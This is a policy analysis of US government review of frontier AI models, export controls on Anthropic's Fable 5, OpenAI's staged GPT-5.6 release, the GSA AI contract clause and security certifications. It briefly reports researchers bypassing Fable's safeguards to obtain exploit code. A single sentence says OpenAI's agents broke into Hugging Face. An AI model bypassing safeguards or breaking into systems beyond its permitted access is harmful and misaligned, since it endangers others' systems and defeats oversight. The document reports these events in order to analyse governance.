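The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the federal government. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for an attacker who got past those safeguards.

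NIST's announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to delay a release, so the testing had none of the four parts of a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, the White House wanted a more formal process. It invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on planes. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly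 passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become de facto licensing.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, legal scholars, thought the cancelled draft order was about as mild as one could be. It offered a voluntary review of up to 90 days and expressly ruled out licensing. They conceded that a company that took part would release its model later than a rival that didn't, and that officials could unfairly favour some companies or groups when choosing who got early access. They still preferred a written process, because without one the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They warned that after a serious AI cyberattack, a White House with no process would improvise under pressure and overreach.

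### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, with a review of up to 30 days. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Five clauses matter here:

- **Section 3(a)** tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
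- **Section 3(b)** tells them to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early.
- **Section 3(c)** provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".
- **Section 5(a)** preserves the powers that agencies already have by law.
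- **Section 5(c)** prevents anyone from using the order to claim enforceable rights against the government.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Section 3(c) limits only section 3, so the Commerce Department can still use its separate power over exports to require a company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to a technology.

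Some critics thought the order was too weak. Representative Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review" (quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack those safeguards.

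At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. It also reports that American export controls had never been used this way, because earlier ones had focused on chips and computing power. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

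Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including much weaker ones. If so, the technique gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, and the directive contained no reasoning to compare them with.

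Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, officials let some American organisations use Mythos again. On June 30, they lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

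Anthropic's list of commitments includes earlier government access to some models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic describes these as partly a continuation of earlier work and may have offered some of them anyway, but it was in a weak position to bargain while trying to get its main product back. Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

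### OpenAI waits for a green light

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

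Accounts differ on how much say officials had over that group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the government had to clear customers first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* also describes case-by-case approval, on unknown criteria. OpenAI called the preview the best path to a wide release within weeks, but added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

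OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. It had received what it called a green light from the government. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman describes a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

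Agencies completed the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. Three days later, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The framework is unclassified, but officials did not publish it. The Next Web quotes an official who said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified.

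Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people whom the officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the developer must limit its own staff's access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Several officials share responsibility for the review, and no single office is in charge.

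Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then examine a model very similar to the final product, but a delay at that stage is expensive for the developer. Apollo's objection to testing only finished models also applies.

The secrecy affects companies unequally. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. A smaller developer that nobody briefed has to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to join, a problem Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the meeting.

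Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. CAISI and the British institute had jointly tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, according to NIST (2025). If the British institute is a trusted partner, the order's timetable would let American agencies examine a model before the institute does.

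### Does this amount to a licence?

| Part of a licence | Executive order | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | None required | None needed for the launch; needed later to restore access | OpenAI waited for clearance before the public release |
| Standard | A secret threshold for which models to review; no pass mark | None in the directive | None published |
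| Power to refuse | None | Commerce could block foreigners' access | Officials could only ask |
| Penalty | None | Legal penalties for defying export controls | None for launching anyway, but a risk of export controls |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that a series of steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. In its view, the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every future frontier model. OpenAI had seen a rival lose its best product, and two weeks later it did what officials asked.

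The administration calls the process voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order supports that description. According to JURIST, the White House describes its approach as working "hand-in-hand with American industry". A defender could add that Commerce used an existing legal power to deal with a specific report, and that OpenAI got clearance in less than half of the 30 days.

The Center for American Progress is less convincing when it suggests that officials were punishing companies for refusing requests. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch, so the export controls were not a penalty for skipping the review. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, which makes its motives hard to judge, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. For other developers, though, Anthropic's cooperation makes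 the episode more worrying, because sharing the model in advance did not protect it from a sudden ban.

The power to refuse is also narrower than it looked in June. The directive covered only foreign nationals, and Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. A developer that can check nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar directive, though it would lose its foreign customers and the help of its foreign engineers.

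The review is probably mandatory in practice for the developer of a closed frontier model. Refusal could lead to a ban at 90 minutes' notice, and officials would notice a launch they had not been told about. The developer could avoid the review by giving its weights away or staying behind the frontier, but either would undermine its business. The review is still not a full licence, because a company that launched without approval would break no law unless Commerce had already imposed controls. Clearance also gives a company little security, because no published rule limits when officials can reverse it.

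These events are not a fair test of Frazier and Rozenshtein's case for a written process. Officials restricted both companies' models after Trump signed the order but before the framework existed, so they were still improvising. The framework may have made later reviews more predictable for the companies that have read it. But Frazier and Rozenshtein also wanted rules that people could contest, and outsiders cannot contest the framework because they have never seen it.

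### What a developer does not know

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but argues that developers need clear procedures. Some of the information they need could be public without revealing how the NSA tests a model.

A developer about to spend several months training a new model needs to know whether the model will be covered, so that it can plan for a review and arrange secure storage. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate" but does not guarantee that they will. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. AI developers could similarly use a public threshold for computing power to judge when to expect a review. It would be a crude guide,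 because later training can make a model more dangerous without using much computing power.

Once the review starts, the developer needs a deadline. The order allows "up to 30 days" but does not specify when that period begins, whether officials can extend it, or what happens if they have not finished by the end. De Mooy proposes that the developer should be free to release the model when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. Without such a default, a company that has promised its customers a launch date has to keep asking officials for an answer.

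If officials object, the developer needs their reasons in writing. Anthropic spent the first hours after the directive working out which report had caused it. It could then fix the weakness the report described, but other developers still could not tell how serious a weakness must be to justify a ban. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that ranks techniques for getting past safeguards by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how hard they are to discover. Officials would not have to follow the scale, but it would give both sides a common way to describe a problem.

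The developer also has no set route of appeal. Section 5(c) rules out claims based on the order itself, but not challenges to an export directive under other laws. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Anthropic's models, has sued the government over the directive. Anthropic negotiated instead, which HSF Kramer suggests may be faster than going to court. Negotiation is less realistic for a company like Ostrey, which could lose its product overnight without ever having dealt with the officials responsible.

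### What has changed since August

The framework came under more pressure in early September. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reported that officials had not let companies scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final version also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

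The same day, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition included groups from both left and right, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

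The September 29 accord does not set terms for the government's own review. The task force's October instruction to report rogue behaviour partly fills the gap in incident reporting, although reports to officials may not reach the public.

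## How do government purchasing rules reach companies that never sell to government?

The government's review of unreleased models covers a handful of frontier developers. Its purchasing rules affect many more companies, because a federal contract can impose duties on the contractor's suppliers, who often sell the same product to all their customers. The main example is GSAR 552.239-7001, the AI clause that Ostrey would have to accept from its federal customer. The General Services Administration (GSA) put the final version into force on October 19, 2026, after drafts in March and June.

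### From a federal contract to everyone else's software

Suppose Ostrey wins the federal agency as a customer. The clause becomes part of their contract and binds Ostrey directly. Ostrey's agent sends government paperwork to the frontier developer whose model it rents, so Ostrey must also write the relevant duties into its contract with the developer. This is called flow-down, a contract term that requires a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. The developer then owes those duties even if it has never dealt with the agency.

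Some duties also change the product. According to Zava (2026), *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the final clause's paragraph on AI agents requires the contractor to supply a summary of the steps its system records, such as which model handled a request, which sources it retrieved and which human reviewers had access. Once Ostrey has built this feature for the agency, it has to decide whether to give it to the bank and the hospital too.

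The decision depends mostly on cost. Suppose keeping these records for every customer would cost Ostrey $50,000 a year, while maintaining a second version of the agent would require an engineer paid $180,000 a year. Ostrey will give the records to everyone, so the bank will benefit from the federal rule too. Other terms are less likely to spread. The agency's right to own custom work doesn't change the software, so the bank gets the same right only if it negotiates for it.

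Government purchasing rules can fail to benefit private customers. One reason is that a large vendor can afford to make a separate government version, and private customers don't benefit from features that exist only in that version. Anthropic, for example, offered agencies a product called Claude for Government at $1 per user (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

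A supplier can also avoid the duties by not handling government data. The June draft imposed duties on suppliers throughout the supply chain, according to their role (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know that a contractor is using their model. Nvidia argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. Under the final policy, contractors must pass the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If Ostrey ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer would have no duties to the agency.

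Finally, the supplier might refuse. Baker Botts, a law firm that analysed the March draft, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company rents its model on standard online terms that it cannot negotiate, yet it would have had to answer for the developer's compliance. The final clause is somewhat less demanding. It requires "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, evidence such as signed statements from them, and a report to the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Ostrey still cannot make the developer sign. Its best hope is that the developer wants federal customers and so has already prepared terms that satisfy the clause.

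### The budget office's instructions

The clause is based on three memos from OMB, the White House budget office. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires impact assessments for the highest-stakes uses. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI and directs them to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and use American AI as much as possible.

The memo M-26-04 followed in December 2025. It carries out an executive order from that July, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Baker Botts says the memo makes compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", which could expose a contractor to fraud claims under the False Claims Act.

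These memos are addressed to agencies, so they affect a company only when an agency turns them into contract terms. GSA's March draft, for example, required contractors to hand over whatever information an agency needed for the impact assessment it had to do under M-25-21, information that only the vendor had.

GSA's terms matter to other agencies because they order through its contracts. According to Alston & Bird, GSA intended the June draft to apply to several of these, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals open to agencies across the government. A vendor that drops out of the catalogue loses this way of selling to all of them.

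### What changed between March and October

| Term | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Every AI system used on the contract, within 30 days of award, and any changes made to satisfy foreign or commercial rules | No duty to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets | Documentation and testing methods on request; a summary of an agent's recorded steps |
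| Licence to use | "Any lawful Government purpose"; the system must not refuse because of the vendor's own policies | Only the purposes of the contract, with the features sold commercially | The clause overrides conflicting terms of service; the government can suspend use at any time |
| Data | The government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; no training on them | The government keeps its rights and the training ban; the contractor keeps its earlier material | Wider protection for the contractor's material; a new definition for records that reveal how the government works |
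| "Unbiased" output | Truthful and neutral, without "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Same principles without that example; written notice and a chance to fix faults before termination | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Foreign AI | Total ban, including components | Maximum use of models under US control | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |

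The March draft would have reached furthest, because it covered AI that a contractor merely used while doing the work. An engineering firm with an AI coding assistant might have had to make the assistant's vendor comply. The final clause leaves out a contractor's internal tools unless the government gets access to them or the contracting officer specifies otherwise. But GSA also widened the clause after June. The June draft exempted language models inside common commercial products such as word processors, according to Crowell & Moring. The final text expressly covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature and handles government data.

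The draft terms on foreign AI were close to impossible to apply, because they gave no way to decide whether a system built from parts made in several countries was American. Baker Botts describes a typical system with a model from an American company, training data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world and chips made in Taiwan. The final terms have a narrow exception for fully open models, which requires the developer to publish the model's architecture, weights, code and data. Developers of "open" models often publish only the weights, which isn't enough to qualify.

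The terms on model changes barely differ between the March draft and the final clause. Both require a contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a replacement model before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is minor. The contractor must also report a change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The seven-day deadline for reporting starts only when the contractor identifies the change, so agency staff may already have been relying on the worse model for some time.

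The final duty is weaker if another company controls the model. Ostrey then only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on November 30. Private and public customers alike got 61 days' notice, more than the clause's 30, so for a company that builds on Claude, Anthropic's ordinary practice mattered more here than the federal rule.

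Vendors won most of the argument over political neutrality. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction to the retreat by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who considered the "unbiased AI principles" unworkable both technically and as contract terms. A contractor must still explain on request how it tests for them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the remaining language left officials some room to coerce vendors, though much less than before. "Unsolicited ideological content" has no clear meaning, and the government can suspend a product at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. A cautious vendor may adjust its model to please whoever runs the tests.

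### How a "deviation" skips the queue

GSA brought the clause into force without first amending its published regulations. It used a class deviation, an instruction to its contracting staff to use different text from the official rule for a whole category of contracts. In an April memo on its wider overhaul of the rules, GSA (2026) told staff they "must follow" deviation text in place of the published version. Contracting officers could also apply new text before its effective date.

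GSA's order formally applies only to its employees, but an officer who must include the clause can't offer a contract without it, so the company has to accept it or lose the sale. Officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. According to Will, the deviation will remain GSA's policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which it has announced no dates.

Baker Botts questioned whether GSA could lawfully have taken this shortcut in March. Under federal law, a purchasing policy with a significant effect outside the agency generally cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment. GSA had at first allowed 14 days for comment, in a post on its contracts blog. In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments in the Federal Register until August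 3 and warned that a deviation might follow. GSA received more than 75 comments. The June process answers much of the procedural complaint, although the final wording differs from the draft people commented on.

The comments changed the clause a good deal. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections, one of which was to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Companies too small to follow the Federal Register had less chance to shape the terms, which may now reach them through their customers.

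### When the buyer wants fewer safety limits

A buyer can also pressure a company to remove safeguards. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

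Congress wrote that power to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive military systems. Baker Botts says the department had never used it against an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covers only work on military contracts. On Hegseth's reading, an aircraft parts maker that supplies the military would have to stop using Claude even in its civilian business, and a software firm that never sells to government would have to avoid Claude too if it wanted the parts maker as a customer.

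Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places GSA's March draft in the aftermath of this breakup. The draft would have extended the Pentagon's demand to vendors across GSA's catalogue. It targeted the filters, instructions and usage policies that vendors add to their models, since it did not require retraining. Baker Botts noted that targeting these could conflict with the draft's demand for truthful answers, because vendors sometimes make a model refuse questions it cannot answer reliably.

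The government has a reasonable case for buying from someone else. Elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the armed forces behave, and a commander needs to know that a tool won't stop working because its maker disapproves of the mission. But these concerns don't justify calling a supplier a security risk or pressuring its other customers to leave.

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. But on April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another procurement law while it considered that case. Wilkinson described the legal battle as ongoing in late October.

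The rest of the government soon returned to Claude. On October 27 GSA announced a new agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on it. GSA had already narrowed the licence in its own clause in June, limiting it to the purposes of each contract and the features that vendors sell commercially. A ban on refusals would probably have spread less than a record-keeping feature anyway, because a vendor can relax its filters for one customer by changing some settings, and a hospital would be unlikely to want an agent that followed orders its developer considered dangerous.

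### California and the European Union

California's purchasing rules focus on disclosure. The state's 2024 guidelines require bidders to disclose any generative AI in their product or service and describe the system on a standard factsheet. A firm like Ostrey could reuse most of its answers for private customers.

A network of public buyers revised the EU's model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. A city buying an AI system can attach them to its main contract. The full version is for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, and covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A lighter version is for other systems. Both are voluntary. But the Act's own high-risk requirements are at least a year away, so a city that adopts the clauses now makes its supplier meet similar requirements before the law does. Covington reports that the European Commission has also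 proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to the public sector.

### Do the terms spread to private contracts?

Nobody has yet measured how GSA's clause affects companies that never sell to government. It had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, and companies rarely publish their contracts. Most writing about it so far is advice or prediction.

Zava recommends that private buyers copy the evaluation period, the right to run their own tests and the detailed rules on deletion, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. This recommendation doesn't show that buyers have adopted these terms. The law firm Bradley (2026) expected other agencies to adopt similar terms because M-25-22 applies to them too, and thought a change to the government-wide acquisition rules would probably follow. That forecast concerns federal contracts,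 so it isn't evidence of what a private buyer such as a bank will sign. Law firms also have a commercial interest in persuading clients that new rules are coming.

Baker Botts, by contrast, warned that leading AI companies might give up federal sales instead of accepting the March terms. So far they have kept selling to the government. OpenAI reached a new deal with GSA in September, and Anthropic did in October. These deals don't refute the warning, because GSA had already dropped or softened the terms that worried vendors most.

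There is better evidence from the building industry. In 2014 the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard called LEED. Private developers adopted LEED more often in these cities than in similar cities without the policy, and more local building professionals had trained in the standard. The policies did not apply to private developers, but they gave architects and suppliers a reason to learn the standard.

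AI vendors might respond similarly to GSA's clause. Once Ostrey's engineers know how to build an audit trail, they can offer one to the next customer with little extra work. But developers could show tenants a LEED certificate, while GSA's clause is a long list of contract terms with no certificate, so a private buyer has to know about the terms before it can ask for them.

Any measurement of this effect has to allow for commercial terms influencing government rules. Well before GSA drafted its ban, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train on business customers' data by default, so finding that promise in a bank's contract next year would not show that GSA had influenced it. The clause's 30-day and 15-day evaluation periods would be better evidence, since few private buyers are likely to choose both numbers independently.

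## Which technical and cloud standards must an AI company meet in order to sell?

Most security standards give a vendor a document it can show its next customer, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, but GSA's clause provides no certificate.

### How a question on a form becomes a condition of sale

The bank's security team sends Ostrey a questionnaire of perhaps 200 questions, such as whether it encrypts customer data and how soon a former employee loses access. The bank can't easily check the answers, so even honest ones may not win the sale. An outside auditor's report covers many of the questions, so the bank asks for one at the top of the form. If Ostrey has no report, someone at the bank must read every answer and take responsibility for accepting them. Few purchasing officers will volunteer to do that when a rival vendor has a report, and eventually the bank stops considering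 vendors without one.

The report also saves Ostrey money once it has enough customers. Suppose Ostrey receives 40 questionnaires a year and each takes an engineer 25 hours at $100 an hour. Answering them all costs $100,000. If an audit costs $40,000 a year and cuts the work to five hours per questionnaire, the total, including the audit, falls to $60,000. At these prices, the audit saves money if Ostrey receives more than 20 questionnaires a year. A younger company with fewer customers would buy one only if a customer insisted.

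Microsoft has built such a condition into its purchasing software. Suppliers that handle its confidential or personal data must declare every year that they meet its data protection requirements. The current version has 63, according to the accounting firm SC&H's *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* (2026). Requirements for AI took effect in September 2024, according to Schellman's *Microsoft's SSPA Program Update* (2025). Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), a supplier of AI systems must now provide independent proof that it meets the AI requirements, either by hiring an assessor or by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The rule applies to companies that run or integrate someone else's model, so it would cover Ostrey.

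If a supplier misses the 90-day deadline for its yearly declaration, its status changes from "Green" to "Red" and Microsoft's purchasing tools block new orders. The compliance team has no authority to extend the deadline. According to Microsoft's *SSPA* page, new suppliers cannot start work until they finish the process.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is optional even for Microsoft's suppliers, but the alternative is less useful to them. It is an assessment against Microsoft's own requirements, reported in a letter on Microsoft's template, so other customers have little reason to accept it. The supplier pays for the assessment and must fix every failing before submitting the letter. Microsoft therefore receives a clean letter however many problems the assessor found.

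### What the main standards cover

| Standard | Who wrote it | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | Security controls, plus optional subjects such as privacy | An accounting firm | No expiry date, but buyers usually want a report from the past year | Any optional subject the company didn't choose |
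| ISO/IEC 27001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | How the company manages information security | A certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | Offices and products outside the stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How the company manages its AI systems | A certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | Any minimum score for a model |
| FedRAMP | A federal programme run by GSA, using NIST's security controls | The security of a cloud service | An independent assessor, then federal reviewers | As long as the service passes continuing checks | Whether a model's answers are right |
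| CMMC | Defense Department, using NIST's security requirements | How a contractor protects defence information | The contractor, an outside assessor or the government, depending on the level | One year at the lowest level, three at the others | Systems that never touch defence information |

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on controls that the company has described. In a Type 1 report, the firm judges only whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, it tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. If Ostrey promises to close a departing employee's account within 24 hours, the auditor might pick 10 of the year's departures and check the logs for each. The report lists any failures, so a buyer who reads it in full can learn a good deal. Companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality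 agreement.

ISO/IEC 27001 mainly covers how a company makes decisions about security. The company must identify its security risks, decide how to treat each one, put someone in charge and audit itself. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. The certificate is short and public, but the buyer has to check what it covers. Microsoft tells suppliers of online software not to send a certificate that covers only a data centre when the contract calls for one that covers the software.

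ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. A company must set an AI policy, assess how its systems could affect people, keep track of its data and suppliers, and monitor systems in use. The standard leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic, one of the first frontier developers to obtain the certificate, announced it in January 2025.

### FedRAMP, from a memo to a statute

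A cloud company used to face a separate security review from each federal agency it wanted to sell to. In 2011 the White House budget office issued a memo setting up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies could share a single review. The memo was the programme's only basis until 2022, according to *FedRAMP Authorization Act*, a paper from the government software reseller Carahsoft.

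Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022 as part of the yearly defence bill, with a five-year expiry. Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023) explains that the Act created a "presumption of adequacy" for services that already have an authorisation. Agencies must check whether an authorisation exists before starting their own review, and must reuse the earlier work where practicable. They can still add requirements of their own, and an agency official still has to approve each service for that agency's use. An agency that finds the existing material seriously deficient must record its reasons, according to the US Code text on GovInfo. The Act therefore gave legal backing to a practice that was already a condition of sale.

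The process remained slow despite the law. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024. Final authorisations took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. A company also generally needed an agency to sponsor it, which was difficult for a newcomer with no federal customers.

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a faster route to authorisation. It replaces much of the written description of a company's security with automated evidence, measured against "Key Security Indicators". That August, FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to chatbots for federal workers. To qualify, a service had to keep customers' data separate, offer features such as single sign-on, and be ready for authorisation within two months. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's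 council of chief information officers. The criteria included no test of what the chatbot would say or do. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) said the new policies would also remove the need for an agency sponsor.

The faster route still took time. The target for ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the priority list, was a low-level authorisation by early November 2025, but a long government shutdown intervened. At the end of December, GSA still expected to complete the first three AI authorisations in January. OpenAI (2026) announced the more demanding "Moderate" authorisation on April 27.

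A week later, FedRAMP renamed authorisations "certifications" and replaced its impact levels with Classes A to D, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026). Class C roughly matches the old moderate level, the most common one. The search company Perplexity was the first to earn a full Class C certification under the 2026 rules, according to Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (2026). OpenAI's certification and a lower-level one for Google's Gemini for Government date from the pilot. Nearly 100 other products, including one from Anthropic, had started the process by early November. From January 2027, a yearly independent assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

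Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, investigated a large Microsoft cloud product that FedRAMP approved under its old, slow system even though reviewers could not vouch for it. The reviewers complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation", and Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers. Because of the presumption of adequacy, other agencies could then rely on the approval instead of repeating the review. This saves work, but it also means that a mistake in one review can affect every agency that relies on it.

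### Defence contractors and their software

The Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks that depend on how sensitive the information is:

- **Level 1** has 15 basic requirements, and the contractor assesses itself every year.
- **Level 2** has 110 requirements, for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified material such as technical drawings. Some assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor every three years.
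- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programmes, and government staff do the assessment.

The department began putting CMMC into new contracts in November 2025. Its timetable called for outside assessments to become a general requirement for Level 2 on November 10, 2026, and for full coverage two years later. A contractor without the required level cannot win the contract, and the requirement also applies to subcontractors that handle the same information.

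CMMC can affect Ostrey even if it never deals with the Pentagon. Suppose an aircraft parts maker wants Ostrey's agent to read its technical drawings. Defence rules require contractors that store such material in the cloud to use a provider that meets FedRAMP's moderate level or has equivalent security, so Ostrey would lose the customer if it had neither.

In the defence act passed in December 2025, Congress told the department to go further and create a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the military. The framework is supposed to build on existing schemes such as CMMC and address risks such as poisoned training data, tampering and theft by insiders. These requirements would help protect a model from attackers but would not ensure that it makes good decisions.

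### A certified company with a failing model

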